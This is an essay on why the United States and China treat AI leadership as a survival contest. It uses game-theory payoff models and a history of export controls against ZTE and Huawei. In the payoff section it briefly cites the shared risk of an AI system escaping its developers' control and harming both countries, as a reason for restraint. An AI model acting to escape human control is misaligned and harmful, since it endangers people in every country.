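# Why the United States and China treat leadership in AI as a matter of survival

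## What a zero-sum contest is, and how export controls work

The United States and China have the world's two largest economies and its two leading AI industries. Since 2018, US administrations of both parties have restricted what American companies, and many foreign ones, may sell to Chinese technology firms, and China has responded with its own restrictions. Both governments treat AI as a source of national power and speak as if only one of them can come out ahead. President Trump declared in July 2025 that America had started the AI race and would win it, according to Babic and Wong's *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). China's 2017 national AI plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030 and tied the technology to national security. Yet the two countries still trade on a large scale. American exports to China came to $124.6 billion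 in 2020, two years into the dispute, according to Kot's *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (2025). They also share risks, since a war that began with a machine's error, or an AI system that its developers could no longer control, would harm people in both countries.

A contest is zero-sum when whatever one side gains, the other loses. Chess is zero-sum, but trade normally isn't, because buyer and seller both expect to gain. The economist Thomas Schelling, who brought game theory (the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose) into the study of nuclear strategy, thought that states are almost never in zero-sum contests. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he allowed for pure conflict only in a war of complete extermination. In any other war, both sides want to avoid some of the same damage, and each can do well by its own standards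 without ruining the other. In *The Strategy of Inflicting Costs* (1967), he added that about the only thing that could make a war zero-sum was a stubborn belief that it was, because people would then fight it that way.

### Relative gains and the security dilemma

States sometimes pass up bargains that would benefit both sides. One reason is a concern for relative gains, meaning how much a state gains compared with its rival. Realists in international relations start from the absence of any authority above states. They hold that a government can rely only on its own strength and so must watch how much the other side gains from a deal. The Open University course *China and the USA* quotes the realist Kenneth Waltz, who thought that even large gains for both sides would not bring cooperation "so long as each fears how the other will use its increased capabilities". The course also describes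 a worry about dependence. If one partner needs the trade much more than the other does, that need gives the other a means of coercion.

The harm this concern does depends on the setting. Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, found that it hampers cooperation between two states but matters much less when there are more than two competitors. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, attributed it to the constraints states face, whereas earlier writers had attributed it to what states want. Washington and Beijing feel it more keenly when they see themselves as the only competitors, although companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan supply much of what both need.

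A state can also frighten its neighbours without wanting anything from them. In a security dilemma, the steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe, so it responds in kind. The classic account, *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* by the political scientist Robert Jervis (1978), gives the example of Britain, which needed a navy large enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size inevitably threatened every country with a coast, a merchant fleet or colonies. The paper also reprints part of a British army memorandum of 1903 on whether to build a railway to Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan. Britain would gain if it built alone and be much worse off if Russia built alone. If both built, they would spend a good deal of money and neither would gain an advantage. The memorandum favoured building and did not mention the possibility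 that neither side might build.

The dilemma is worst when an observer cannot tell a peaceful step from a hostile one, which is difficult with AI because the same chips can train a model that searches for medicines and a model that picks targets. Kot argues that the difficulty is only partly technical. Foreign governments also look at how firmly a state controls its private companies and how closely its civilian and military industries work together, and both have become harder to judge in China under Xi Jinping. Kot bases this on a single case, American policy toward China, and warns that it may not apply to others. But it explains why Washington now gives so little weight to a Chinese company's assurances about civilian use.

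### The same choice with different payoffs

A small numerical example shows how these fears affect a government's choices. Suppose the United States and China each choose between racing and restraint, which means accepting limits on how fast they build the most capable AI. "Racing" here covers the whole competition. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) found that scholars mostly avoid calling that competition an arms race because AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon system.

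Each government gets a payoff of 4 if both restrain themselves and 2 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 1. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story in Rousseau in which hunters will catch a stag if they all stay at their posts, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others go hungry. Mutual restraint is the best result for each side, and neither has a reason to abandon it. Mutual racing is also stable, because a government that restrains itself while the other races gets 1 instead of 2.

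Each side's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts the other. If *p* is the probability that the other side shows restraint, restraint is worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p* on average, and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*. Restraint is the better choice whenever *p* is above 50%.

Suppose each government comes to believe that losing would be fatal, and the payoff for restraining alone falls from 1 to −5. Restraint is then worth 9*p* − 5 and racing is still worth 2 + *p*, so restraint is the better choice only if *p* is above 87.5%. Neither side has become greedier, and both still prefer mutual restraint to any other outcome. But a trust level of 80%, which would have been ample before, now leads both to race.

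That drop from 1 to −5 represents leadership in AI becoming an existential priority, a goal that a government treats as necessary to its survival and so will not trade away for other goods. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited was the main driver of the security dilemma. A hunter who will starve if he eats nothing today is likely to take the rabbit, however much he trusts his companions. American officials had the same argument over the hydrogen bomb, disagreeing about the size of the payoff if the Soviets built it first. Opponents of a crash programme believed the country had enough of a margin to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates believed such a lead would make catastrophe all but certain.

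Changing the payoffs in the original example can turn it into a prisoner's dilemma or a zero-sum game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the lone racer does best of all. If that payoff rises from 3 to 5 and the others stay the same, racing beats restraint by exactly 1 whatever the other side does, so trust no longer helps. Jervis notes that this holds for a single round, and that players who expect to meet again indefinitely can sustain cooperation. In a strictly zero-sum game, each government cares only about its margin over the other, which is its own payoff minus its rival's. With the original payoffs, a lone racer then gets 2 and its rival −2, while mutual restraint and mutual racing are both worth 0, so the two governments have no joint gain to negotiate over.

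| | Stag hunt | Stag hunt, losing seems fatal | Prisoner's dilemma | Strictly zero-sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 4, 4 | 0, 0 |
| Both race | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| One races, the other restrains | 3, 1 | 3, −5 | 5, 1 | 2, −2 |
| Restraint pays if the rival's chance of restraining is | above 50% | above 87.5% | (never pays) | (never pays) |

Concern about relative gains can make restraint harder well before it reaches that extreme. If each government in the original stag hunt subtracts a fifth of its rival's payoff from its own, the confidence each needs that the other will show restraint rises from 50% to 75%. If each subtracts a third or more, restraint never beats racing.

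A shared risk of catastrophe means the contest can't be strictly zero-sum. In a strictly zero-sum game, any change that makes one side worse off makes the other better off, but an AI system that escaped control and did great harm in both countries would leave both worse off. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) describes a race that AI itself wins and all humanity loses. For the contest to remain zero-sum, a government would have to be indifferent between both countries thriving and both perishing, because neither country has a lead in either case.

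The shared risk also counteracts the fear of losing. In the earlier case where losing seems fatal, a race by either side or both might carry an expected loss of 6 for each country, for instance from a 10% chance of a disaster that sets each back by 60. Racing alone would then be worth −3, racing together −4, and restraining alone −11. The required trust would fall from 87.5% back to 50%. In the prisoner's dilemma, any expected loss above 1 removes the temptation to race against a rival who restrains.

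*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) presents a fuller model of this kind for superintelligence, meaning AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every intellectual task. In the model, winning safely has a value of 1, the harm from losing control is the same for both states and can exceed 1, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of AI researchers. If states consider that harm small, the only stable outcome is a race, especially when the two are nearly level. If they consider it large enough, each pauses out of self-interest. Other settings produce a stag hunt, in which each state prefers to pause only if the other does, or a case in which the leader pauses while the laggard continues in the hope of overtaking. The model treats pausing as all-or-nothing, and its thresholds depend on numbers that nobody can measure. Its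 more useful lesson is that a shared risk changes what governments do only if officials believe in it.

*The Manhattan Trap* (2025), which also treats a race to superintelligence as a stag hunt (it uses the term "trust dilemma"), shows how much the best choice depends on the payoffs assumed. It gives each side 10 if both cooperate and 1 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With those payoffs, restraint is the better choice when the chance that the rival will also hold back is greater than one in nine. The paper also describes a case in which the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if the United States does not. A government that considers a Chinese success no better than human extinction will go ahead. People who accept the idea of a race and people who reject it often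 agree about the logic but disagree about whether those two outcomes are equally bad.

They differ over *p* as well. The calculations above treat the rival's behaviour as fixed, but *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a state which holds back makes its opponent substantially less likely to race. Suspicion can also reinforce itself, because a hunter who says he doubts the others gives them a reason to doubt him. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) finds this pattern in AI diplomacy, where every major player professes support for responsible AI but puts off concrete limits because it is trying to lead. Babic and Wong are more hopeful and call AI competition a stag hunt, partly because many people can use the same model without using it up. That is true of a published model, but it leaves open what a rival's army might do with one, and fear of that changes the payoffs.

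### AI chips and the firms that make them

Schelling pointed out that a rivalry can include zero-sum contests even if it is not zero-sum as a whole. An example is a struggle over which side gets a piece of technology that will matter in later bargaining. Competition for advanced chips is close to zero-sum because makers cannot keep up with demand, so a chip that goes to one country's data centre is unavailable to the other's.

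An AI chip is a processor that carries out very many simple multiplications at the same time. These make up most of the arithmetic in training and running an AI model. The best-known AI chips are the graphics processing units, or GPUs, made by the American company Nvidia. The processing power they provide is called compute, and it strongly affects how large a model a developer can train and how many people can use it afterwards. Developers of frontier models, the most capable at a given time, link together tens of thousands of these chips or more.

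Nvidia designs its chips and has other companies make them, chiefly TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints the finest layers of a circuit with machines from ASML in the Netherlands, the only company that sells lithography equipment using extreme ultraviolet light. Each machine produces that light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second. The fast memory beside the processor comes mainly from two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and from Micron in the United States. American firms also lead in chip-design software and in many of the tools that deposit, etch and inspect the layers. A newcomer would have to match all these suppliers and then learn, over years of production, how to keep defects low enough that most chips on a wafer work.

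Each of these stages is a chokepoint because many depend on it and few can supply it, so those few can cut others off. The American share of the supply is large enough that the United States can apply its own law to most of the rest.

### How a US export control works

An export control is a legal rule that bans sending a product, technology or service abroad, or requires a government licence to do so. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces the American rules for goods with both civilian and military uses. An exporter has to establish what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it.

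The Commerce Control List describes controlled goods by their technical features, often with a numerical threshold. Kot gives an early example from rules dating from 1996, which let American firms sell computers to civilian users in China without a licence if the machines performed no more than 7,000 million theoretical operations per second. The limit for military users was 2,000 million. The Entity List names foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence, and for many of them the department refuses nearly every application. Officials created the list in 1997 to stop goods reaching programmes for weapons of mass destruction, and later widened it to cover anyone acting against US national security or foreign policy interests. By April 2025 it held 1,065 Chinese entries, second only to Russia's 1,083.

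Export controls can restrict trade without banning it. Under a 2007 rule, Washington would generally approve sales to China for civilian use and deny those that would contribute directly and significantly to Chinese military power. In 2020, about $22.6 billion of American exports to China involved items under some form of control, and 97.9% of those exports went without an individual licence. This kind of system works only if officials can tell civilian buyers from military ones, so it became harder to maintain as they lost confidence that they could.

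Export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. In 1976 a Pentagon panel concluded that protecting design and manufacturing know-how mattered more than protecting finished products. *From Cold War Sanctions to Weaponized Interdependence* (Kline and Hwang, 2021) describes this finding as a lasting influence on the field. An engineer who explains a process to a foreign customer can therefore need a licence, just as a company shipping a machine does.

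The controls described so far would not cover a chip that a Taiwanese factory makes and sells to a Chinese customer, since nothing leaves the United States. The foreign direct product rule closes that gap by extending American controls to goods made abroad if they are the direct product of certain American technology or software, or if they come from a plant whose essential equipment is itself such a product. Each version of the rule specifies which technologies count and which destinations or buyers it covers. If a foreign-made chip meets those terms, its maker needs permission from the US government to ship it. A company that ignores the rule risks penalties and the loss of its American suppliers, which few advanced chipmakers could operate without.

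Allies have long resented this kind of reach. In a 1984 memo, the British computer manufacturer ICL complained of American "technological imperialism" (Krige and Daniels, *Change and Continuity in US Export Control Policy*, Issues in Science and Technology, 2023).

### CoCom and the sliding scale

During the Cold War, Washington tried to get the same result by agreement. In 1949 the United States and its NATO allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, which Japan later joined. Members agreed on what they would not sell to communist countries and asked one another for exceptions. They acted together because if one member withheld a machine tool and another sold it, the first lost the business and the buyer still got the tool.

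China at first faced stricter export controls than the Soviet Union. After it entered the Korean War, Kot recounts, the United States and its allies stopped selling it anything on CoCom's lists. The Europeans and Japanese dropped the extra restrictions on China in 1958, but Washington kept its own embargo until 1971. American officials later wanted China as a counterweight to Moscow, so in the 1980s they allowed it to buy computers, telecommunications gear and even equipment for making semiconductors.

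CoCom's members often quarrelled. In the early 1980s the Reagan administration imposed controls on British, French and West German firms to make them break contracts for a Soviet gas pipeline. Their governments resisted until Washington backed down. CoCom dissolved in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, is voluntary, names no target countries and includes Russia, so it gives Washington little help in holding back China.

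A rule of thumb about how much to withhold grew alongside these institutions. Krige and Daniels write that by the 1970s the main aim of American controls was to keep rivals at least one generation behind in militarily significant technology. Under this approach, known as the sliding scale, the United States lets a rival advance but keeps it a fixed number of generations behind. As American industry moves on to a newer product, officials raise the threshold and allow sales of an older one. The policy allows trade while limiting the rival's relative gains. American firms earn money to spend on the next generation and the buyer gets better machines than it had, but the lead stays the same.

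A sliding scale for export controls makes sense only if a government believes a fixed lead will keep it safe. The Biden administration abandoned this approach in 2022.

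## 2018 to 2020: the first use of export controls against ZTE and Huawei

In 2018, four years before it gave up the sliding scale, Washington began using export controls to cut off individual Chinese companies. The first two large companies it targeted were ZTE and Huawei, which make mobile phones and the equipment that carries phone and internet traffic. Neither was mainly an AI company, but both governments learned from their cases how much damage a country could do by withholding chips, and Beijing concluded that it could not count on being able to buy them.

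### What each government had announced by 2017

In May 2015, China's State Council issued Made in China 2025, a plan to upgrade the country's manufacturing. It covered ten industries, including information technology, robotics and aircraft, and its best-known target was for Chinese suppliers to provide 70% of core components and basic materials by 2025. The 2017 AI plan aimed for China to keep pace with the leading countries by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and lead the world by 2030. It also called for civilian and military researchers to share their results.

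In an April 2016 speech that Axios' *U.S. smackdown of ZTE proves Xi's point* quotes, Xi complained that core internet technology was "controlled by others" and called this China's greatest hidden danger. He compared a company that relied on foreign components, however large, to a house on someone else's foundations that might collapse at the first blow.

The US National Security Strategy of December 2017 concluded that earlier governments had been mostly wrong to assume that trade and membership of international institutions would turn rivals into trustworthy partners. It said that both China and Russia wanted a world opposed to American values and interests.

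Each government saw the other's plans as a threat. Christopher Ford, an assistant secretary of state, explained the American view in a State Department paper, *U.S. National Security Export Controls and Huawei* (2020). He called Made in China 2025 a "mortal threat" to technology industries outside China. He thought its purpose was geopolitical as well as commercial, because Chinese theorists count technology and economic strength, along with arms, as parts of a country's "comprehensive national power".

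Chinese writers saw the American measures that followed as containment. Segal (2019), in *Seizing Core Technologies*, found a wide consensus among Chinese officials and academics that Washington meant to slow their country's rise. Li Zheng, of a Chinese institute for international relations, wrote that the United States regarded technology as the "last barrier" against China. Most of these analysts thought Americans were panicking about their own decline, and denied that Chinese industrial policy or the theft of trade secrets had provoked Washington.

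Both readings had some basis. If China makes 70% of its components at home, nobody can easily cut it off, but foreign suppliers also lose most of a very large market. The target could therefore look defensive to Beijing and aggressive to Washington, as in a security dilemma. In 2018 the United States announced 25% tariffs on about 1,300 products that benefited from the plan. The Chinese premier, Li Keqiang, did not name the plan in his address to the national legislature in March 2019 but, as Segal points out, still promised to promote advanced manufacturing in the same areas.

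### ZTE loses its American suppliers

In 1985, a manager from China's state aerospace industry and several colleagues set up the company that became ZTE. By 2018 ZTE had about 80,000 employees, and state-owned enterprises still held an indirect stake. The US House intelligence committee had warned in 2012 that neither ZTE nor Huawei could be trusted to be free of foreign state influence. But the case that nearly destroyed ZTE began with its sales to Iran.

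From about 2010 ZTE broke the US trade embargo on Iran by secretly supplying the country with telecommunications equipment that contained American parts. ZTE set up shell companies, removed logos from packages and referred to its customers in code, according to Bloomberg Businessweek. When American investigators began asking questions, ZTE falsely told them the shipments had stopped. In early 2016 it formed a team of employees to destroy or hide the records. Each team member signed a confidentiality agreement with a penalty of 1 million yuan, or about $150,000, for talking.

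ZTE settled in March 2017. It admitted 380 violations and agreed to penalties of $1.19 billion, of which it paid $892 million. The Commerce Department suspended the other $300 million for a seven-year probation, along with a denial order that would cut ZTE off from American goods for up to seven years. Either penalty could take effect if ZTE lied to the government again. A denial order is harsher than a place on the Entity List because it bans transactions outright, while suppliers can apply for licences to sell to companies on the list.

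ZTE had also told the government that it had disciplined, or soon would discipline, 39 employees and officials for their part in the scheme. When the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for evidence in February 2018, ZTE admitted that it had never sent the promised letters of reprimand, and all but one of the employees concerned had received their bonuses for 2016.

The department now had to choose between the two suspended penalties. Its staff recommended collecting the $300 million. Caixin Global's *U.S. Compliance Team Could Be Part of New ZTE Punishment* (2018) reported that Wilbur Ross, the commerce secretary, told CNBC he had overruled them and chosen the ban. He said he wanted to make sure that the company changed its behaviour. The department announced the seven-year ban on 16 April 2018.

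American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30% of the components in ZTE's products, according to JD Supra's *BIS Activates Export Denial*. Losing that share was enough to stop production, because only American companies made some of the parts ZTE needed, and a phone can't work if it lacks an essential part such as a modem. One employee in Shenzhen told Bloomberg Businessweek that his first reaction to the ban had been "So what?", since his company's equipment went mostly to China and Central Asia. Then production lines began to stop. On 9 May, a little over three weeks after the ban, ZTE announced that its main operations had stopped.

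### Trump's reversal

Xi had raised the matter with Trump the evening before. John Bolton, then Trump's national security adviser, gives the fullest account of their telephone call in his memoir, which Zheng summarises in *John Bolton book reveals 'Xi Jinping's personal appeals to Donald Trump'*. According to Bolton, Trump said he had told Ross to work something out for China. Xi replied that he would then owe Trump a favour, and Trump answered that he was doing it because of Xi. Bolton later fell out with Trump, but Trump's public statements support the main points. On 13 May Trump tweeted that he and Xi were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast" because too many people in China were losing their jobs.

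The next day Trump gave other reasons. He said that ZTE bought many of its parts from American companies, and that its case was part of a larger trade deal and of his personal relationship with Xi (Los Angeles Times, 2018). Beijing had refused to continue trade talks until Washington eased the ban, according to a Reuters report cited by Lawfare. But a week later Steven Mnuchin, the treasury secretary, insisted that there had been "no quid pro quo" (Palmer, *Mnuchin*, 2018).

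ZTE and the department agreed in June on terms that the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Lifts Ban After ZTE Deposits Final Tranche* (2018) sets out. ZTE paid another $1 billion and placed $400 million in escrow, which the government could take if the company broke the rules again. It replaced its entire board and senior leadership. For ten years, it also had to accept a compliance team that the department would select and that would report to the department. The department could activate a new, suspended denial order during the same ten years. Ross said in an interview, reported in Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018), that the government could still "shut them down again". The ban ended in July after 88 days.

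### What the ZTE ban was for

People in Washington disagreed about the purpose of the ban while it was in force. The Commerce Department presented it as law enforcement, and its April announcement, *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), described a regulatory action with no connection to trade policy. Trump treated it as something to bargain with in trade talks. Senator Marco Rubio, who opposed rescuing ZTE, saw the ban as a chance to "impose a real cost on China" for its other conduct as well. The law firm MassPoint PLLC's analysis, *Government Professionals (Staff) Recommended a Lesser Monetary Penalty*, argued that ZTE should be punished only for what it had done, and that Rubio's reason had nothing to do with that.

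Peter Navarro, Trump's trade adviser, adds in *Taking Back Trump's America* that Ross imposed the ban without telling the president. This is a colleague's unfriendly account of Ross, so it deserves some caution, but if true, it would explain why the White House seemed to have no plan for what came next. Kevin Wolf, who had launched the case against ZTE as an official under President Obama, said he was "speechless" at Trump's intervention and was highly confident that no president had intervened in such a case before.

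Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, argued in CSIS's *Beyond the Whiplash of the ZTE Deal* that the reversal confirmed that American sanctions were open to bargaining when other interests were at stake. A foreign government that believes this has reason to look for a concession to offer or a threat to make the next time an American agency penalises one of its companies, and to doubt the agency's legal explanation.

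The ban's effect on ZTE could hardly have surprised officials, because the company had warned them in March that a denial order "would effectively destroy the Company". The bureau quoted the warning in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*. ZTE was arguing that it could not have lied on purpose, because risking so much over a few letters and bonuses would have been irrational. The bureau answered that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation. The bureau's grounds for the ban concerned the company's honesty and did not include China's likely response.

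James Lewis, a former State Department official at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, predicted that response within about a week. He wrote in *ZTE and Building America's Competitors* that the ban would strengthen Beijing's wish to replace American suppliers. He gave the example of commercial satellites, which the Clinton administration had decided to treat as weapons. A satellite worth millions of dollars then needed American permission for export if it contained a single $12 American part. European manufacturers found or developed other parts, and within a few years were advertising satellites free of American controls. China's space programme went ahead anyway. Lewis thought that ZTE deserved punishment but that a large fine would have done less harm to American companies, which was close to what Ross's staff had advised.

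### Huawei and the Entity List

Huawei was a larger and more capable company than ZTE, and a leading supplier of equipment for 5G, the generation of mobile networks that many countries were about to build. American officials feared that Beijing could use this equipment to spy on other countries or shut down their networks in a crisis. Huawei denied spying. In December 2018 Canadian police, at Washington's request, arrested Huawei's chief financial officer, Meng Wanzhou, on suspicion of fraud connected with sanctions on Iran. Trump told Reuters that he would intervene in her case if he thought it necessary for a trade deal with China.

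The Commerce Department put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List in May 2019. Current and former American officials have given several explanations. Ford traced the decision to an indictment in January 2019, after which his bureau nominated the company for the list. Edward Fishman, a former State Department official who wrote a history of economic warfare, attributed it to frustration that Xi had gone back on trade commitments (interview in Folkman 2026, *Edward Fishman on the evolution of economic statecraft*). *Going It Alone* (The Wire China, 2025), an extract from Fishman's book, also describes dismay in the White House that April, when Britain decided to let Huawei help build its 5G network. All these motives may have played a part, but they imply different conditions for ending the penalty. Huawei could answer an indictment in court and Xi could return to a trade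 agreement, but no concession by either would satisfy an official who wanted Huawei out of the world's networks.

Ford's paper also shows that the government restricted exports to Huawei before it had a detailed picture of the company's dependence on American goods, even though that dependence was supposed to make the control work. Most of these exports had not needed a licence before, so the listing gave officials a view of Huawei's American purchases "for the first time".

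The listing "hardly made a dent" in Huawei's business, in Fishman's words. Four days after it took effect, the department issued a temporary licence that allowed some dealings to continue, including support for existing networks and phones. A larger loophole was that the Entity List covered only goods shipped from the United States and foreign-made goods with enough American content, generally more than a quarter of their value. Many chips from factories abroad fell below that threshold, even when an American company sold them. Chipmakers that had invested in American factories lost Huawei's business, while competitors that had moved production overseas kept it. Suppliers in Japan, South Korea and Taiwan took over some of the orders. Huawei also designed many of its own chips, and TSMC manufactured the most advanced of them in Taiwan.

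### The foreign-made chip rules of 2020

Ivan Kanapathy, who worked on China at the National Security Council, recalled that everyone, including the intelligence agencies, called the effort to stop Huawei a lost cause. That changed after Commerce Department officials talked with lobbyists for the American chip industry, who wanted their foreign competitors to face the same restrictions. They revived the foreign direct product rule, which the government had introduced in 1959 and used mainly for military goods and satellites. Applied to Huawei, the rule would cover the foreign chips that had fallen below the content threshold.

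The rule made TSMC choose between Huawei and its American suppliers. Huawei was its second-largest customer after Apple and provided more than 15% of its revenue, but losing the suppliers would have hurt it far more. Fishman compares the rule to the secondary sanctions of the Obama years, which made foreign companies choose between doing business with Iran and with the United States. Nobody could be sure the method would work on Huawei. Giving up Iran had been an easy choice for most companies, and chipmakers had more influence over their own governments than banks did. Beijing might also retaliate.

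Trump chaired a meeting of the National Security Council on the proposal in May 2020. William Barr, the attorney general, was the proposal's most forceful advocate. The FBI had recently told the White House that Huawei equipment in mobile phone towers near military sites in the Midwest could intercept and even disrupt communications about American nuclear weapons. Barr also argued that if Huawei became the backbone of the next internet, China would gain economic leverage far greater than America's power to impose sanctions. Much of this argument's force came from concern about relative gains, because the United States would lose its best means of coercion while its main rival acquired a better one.

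The department issued the rule on 15 May. It required a licence for chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with specified American equipment or software, and gave factories until 14 September to ship chips already in production. Huawei could still buy standard chips that other companies had designed. The department closed this gap in August. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Tightens Export Restrictions on Huawei* (2020) explains that the restriction then applied whether or not a chip was specifically designed by or for Huawei. The department also withdrew most of the temporary licence and listed 38 more affiliates. Ross said Huawei had been working through third parties to obtain American technology.

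*TSMC Confirms Halt to Huawei Shipments In September* (Frumusanu, 2020) reported that TSMC stopped taking new orders from Huawei on the day of the May rule and confirmed in July that shipments would end in September. Huawei had no one else to make its high-end Kirin phone processors and reportedly had to give up producing them. CSET's *'An Act of War'* quotes Wolf as later saying that the rule had brought "all semiconductors on the planet" under American law.

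Britain also reconsidered. It opened an emergency review of Huawei within days of the May rule, because nobody could tell how well the company's equipment would work without advanced chips, or how long Huawei could maintain it without them. In July the government banned Huawei from its 5G network, at a cost of about £2 billion and a delay of up to three years. The security law that Xi had imposed on Hong Kong two weeks earlier made the decision easier. But the change in American licensing rules also helped to bring about the ban, which threats about intelligence sharing and a personal appeal from Trump had failed to secure.

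### How well Washington understood the tool

Fishman's history contains the best evidence that Washington understood the export controls it used against ZTE and Huawei. In his account, the officials behind the Huawei rules never expected Xi to change course, so they made little effort to offer him a way out. They wanted to weaken the companies at the forefront of China's advance and reduce China's role in the world economy. Matt Pottinger, who ran China policy at the National Security Council, recalled that everyone had predicted disaster if the United States took on the world's second-largest economy, but it didn't happen. "We had psyched ourselves out," he said. Judged by these aims, the 2020 rules succeeded quickly. TSMC complied, Britain reversed itself, and Chinese retaliation was mild. Beijing threatened to publish a blacklist of foreign companies, which it had announced the year before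 but never issued.

This defence describes only some of the people in charge. Pottinger wanted lasting damage to Huawei. Trump offered in 2019 to reverse the criminal prosecution of the company if that would help a trade deal, according to Bolton's memoir as quoted in Capacity Media's *Re-election in 2020 shaped Trump's response to Huawei and ZTE*. Ross said he had wanted ZTE to reform. Mnuchin's Treasury never supported the tougher policy. These aims were hard to combine, because a government that wants to hold a company back for good can't offer to lift the penalty as part of a bargain. Beijing and the American companies that sold to Huawei had to guess whether the penalties would last. Fishman writes that officials expected the Huawei effort to be permanent "even if no one said so out loud".

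Officials also learned what the controls would do largely by trying them. The ban on ZTE did more damage than the president would accept. The Huawei listing did much less than officials intended, and the first rule on foreign-made chips had to be fixed within three months. Pottinger's relief that the sky had not fallen suggests that nobody had known how China would react. Fishman's account draws on the recollections of officials who had reason to present their policy as deliberate. The fairest reading is that the government as a whole spent two years without a settled aim or a reliable way to predict the controls' effects, but that by 2020 the China hawks knew what they wanted and had found a rule that achieved it.

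The longer-term effects are harder to judge because they depend on what Chinese companies would have bought without the restrictions. "We need to use the leverage while we've still got it," Pottinger said, which suggests he expected it to fade. If China was going to replace its American suppliers anyway, as Made in China 2025 announced, the United States would gain nothing by waiting. Lewis thought the cut-off was speeding up the replacement. In early 2019 he called it "a really bad idea" and predicted that China would become more aggressive as it needed American technology less. That June, a month after the Huawei listing, Foreign Affairs similarly warned that Washington had underestimated China's ability to do without foreign technology.

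### China's companies turn to domestic suppliers

From April to July 2018, *Science and Technology Daily*, a Chinese state newspaper overseen by the science ministry, ran an unusually frank series on 35 technologies that China had to import. The Chinese term for them, *kabozi*, refers to a hand around the neck, and translators render it as "stranglehold" or "chokepoint". Official documents had long included complaints that others controlled China's core technologies, but they rarely named the technologies or who controlled them. The series named the foreign suppliers and discussed both the good and the bad effects if they stopped selling.

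CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, analysed the articles and found that the worst dependencies were in high-end electronic components and specialised steel alloys, where one or a few companies in the United States or other democracies dominated the market. Chinese companies were partly responsible, because both private and state-owned firms doubted the quality of Chinese goods and often bought from trusted foreign suppliers despite Beijing's industrial plans. Chinese universities also made discoveries that never became products. The articles said that China was catching up through its own research, reverse engineering and the purchase of foreign companies.

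China imported as much as 95% of the high-end processors, reprogrammable chips and chip-design software it used, according to an industry researcher quoted in Caixin Global's *The Wake-Up Call for China's Chip Industry*. SMIC, the country's leading chip manufacturer, was at least five to ten years behind its foreign competitors. The state had supported the industry since 2000, but private investors mostly stayed away because internet companies offered better returns at lower risk. A Chinese phone maker that switched to a domestic chip would have sold a worse phone than its competitors.

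The ZTE ban gave Chinese companies a commercial reason to reconsider buying foreign chips. Even if those chips were better and cheaper, a decision in Washington could now cut off the supply overnight. In the week of the ban, senior Chinese officials met regulators, industry bodies and the national chip fund to discuss speeding up their plans. The fund was soon raising 150 billion yuan, about $22 billion. The appliance maker Gree and the internet company Alibaba each pledged to invest billions of yuan in chips, and Alibaba set up a semiconductor division that September. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, said that companies without core technologies were putting roofs on other people's walls, an image very similar to the one Xi had used in 2016.

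Xi's language became stronger. In April 2018 he called core technologies "important instruments of the state", a phrase Segal did not find in the 2016 speech. He told an audience at a technology company to "cast aside the illusion" and rely on themselves. By September he was saying that foreign protectionism had pushed China towards self-reliance and that this was "not a bad thing".

After Meng's arrest, Huawei's leaders feared the company would meet the same fate as ZTE, so it stockpiled flash memory, integrated circuits and camera parts from Japanese suppliers. Segal reports that Huawei also asked two Taiwanese companies that package and test its chips to move most of that work to mainland China, and talked to TSMC about making some chips in Nanjing. It had developed its own operating systems in case it lost access to Google's and Microsoft's. These measures helped Huawei survive the 2019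 listing, but they could not make up for the loss of TSMC, because no factory on the mainland could make chips as advanced as TSMC's.

Some of the talk of a wake-up call was self-interested. Hu Weiwu, the engineer behind a Chinese processor called Loongson, called the ZTE affair a chance to turn a crisis into an opportunity and urged the government to promote domestic chips, which would have included his own. Promising investment was also easier than making competitive chips. Beijing already wanted independence before the ZTE affair and had been spending heavily on the industry for years, which supports Pottinger's view. Lewis was right about the companies, which had resisted the policy when it meant buying inferior parts but accepted it once Washington had made foreign parts unreliable. Foreign Affairs described the result as a "powerful new consensus" behind slogans that the technology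 industry had previously adopted reluctantly.

The Huawei rules of 2020 turned that consensus into a national programme. In September that year, Xi told scientists that China still relied on imports for some critical devices, components and raw materials. The education ministry put a summary of the 35 stranglehold technologies on its website the same month. The government's main science funding body started an emergency research project on the problem, according to The Asymmetric, a newsletter on Chinese technology. Analysts told the South China Morning Post that reducing dependence on American technology was a central idea in the five-year plan for 2021 to 2025. Progress has been uneven. Caixin Global's *China's US Import Dependence Is Narrowing Unevenly* (2026) still counted 158 categories of goods in which China was more than 30% dependent on the United States.

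## From 2018: scientific cooperation comes under suspicion

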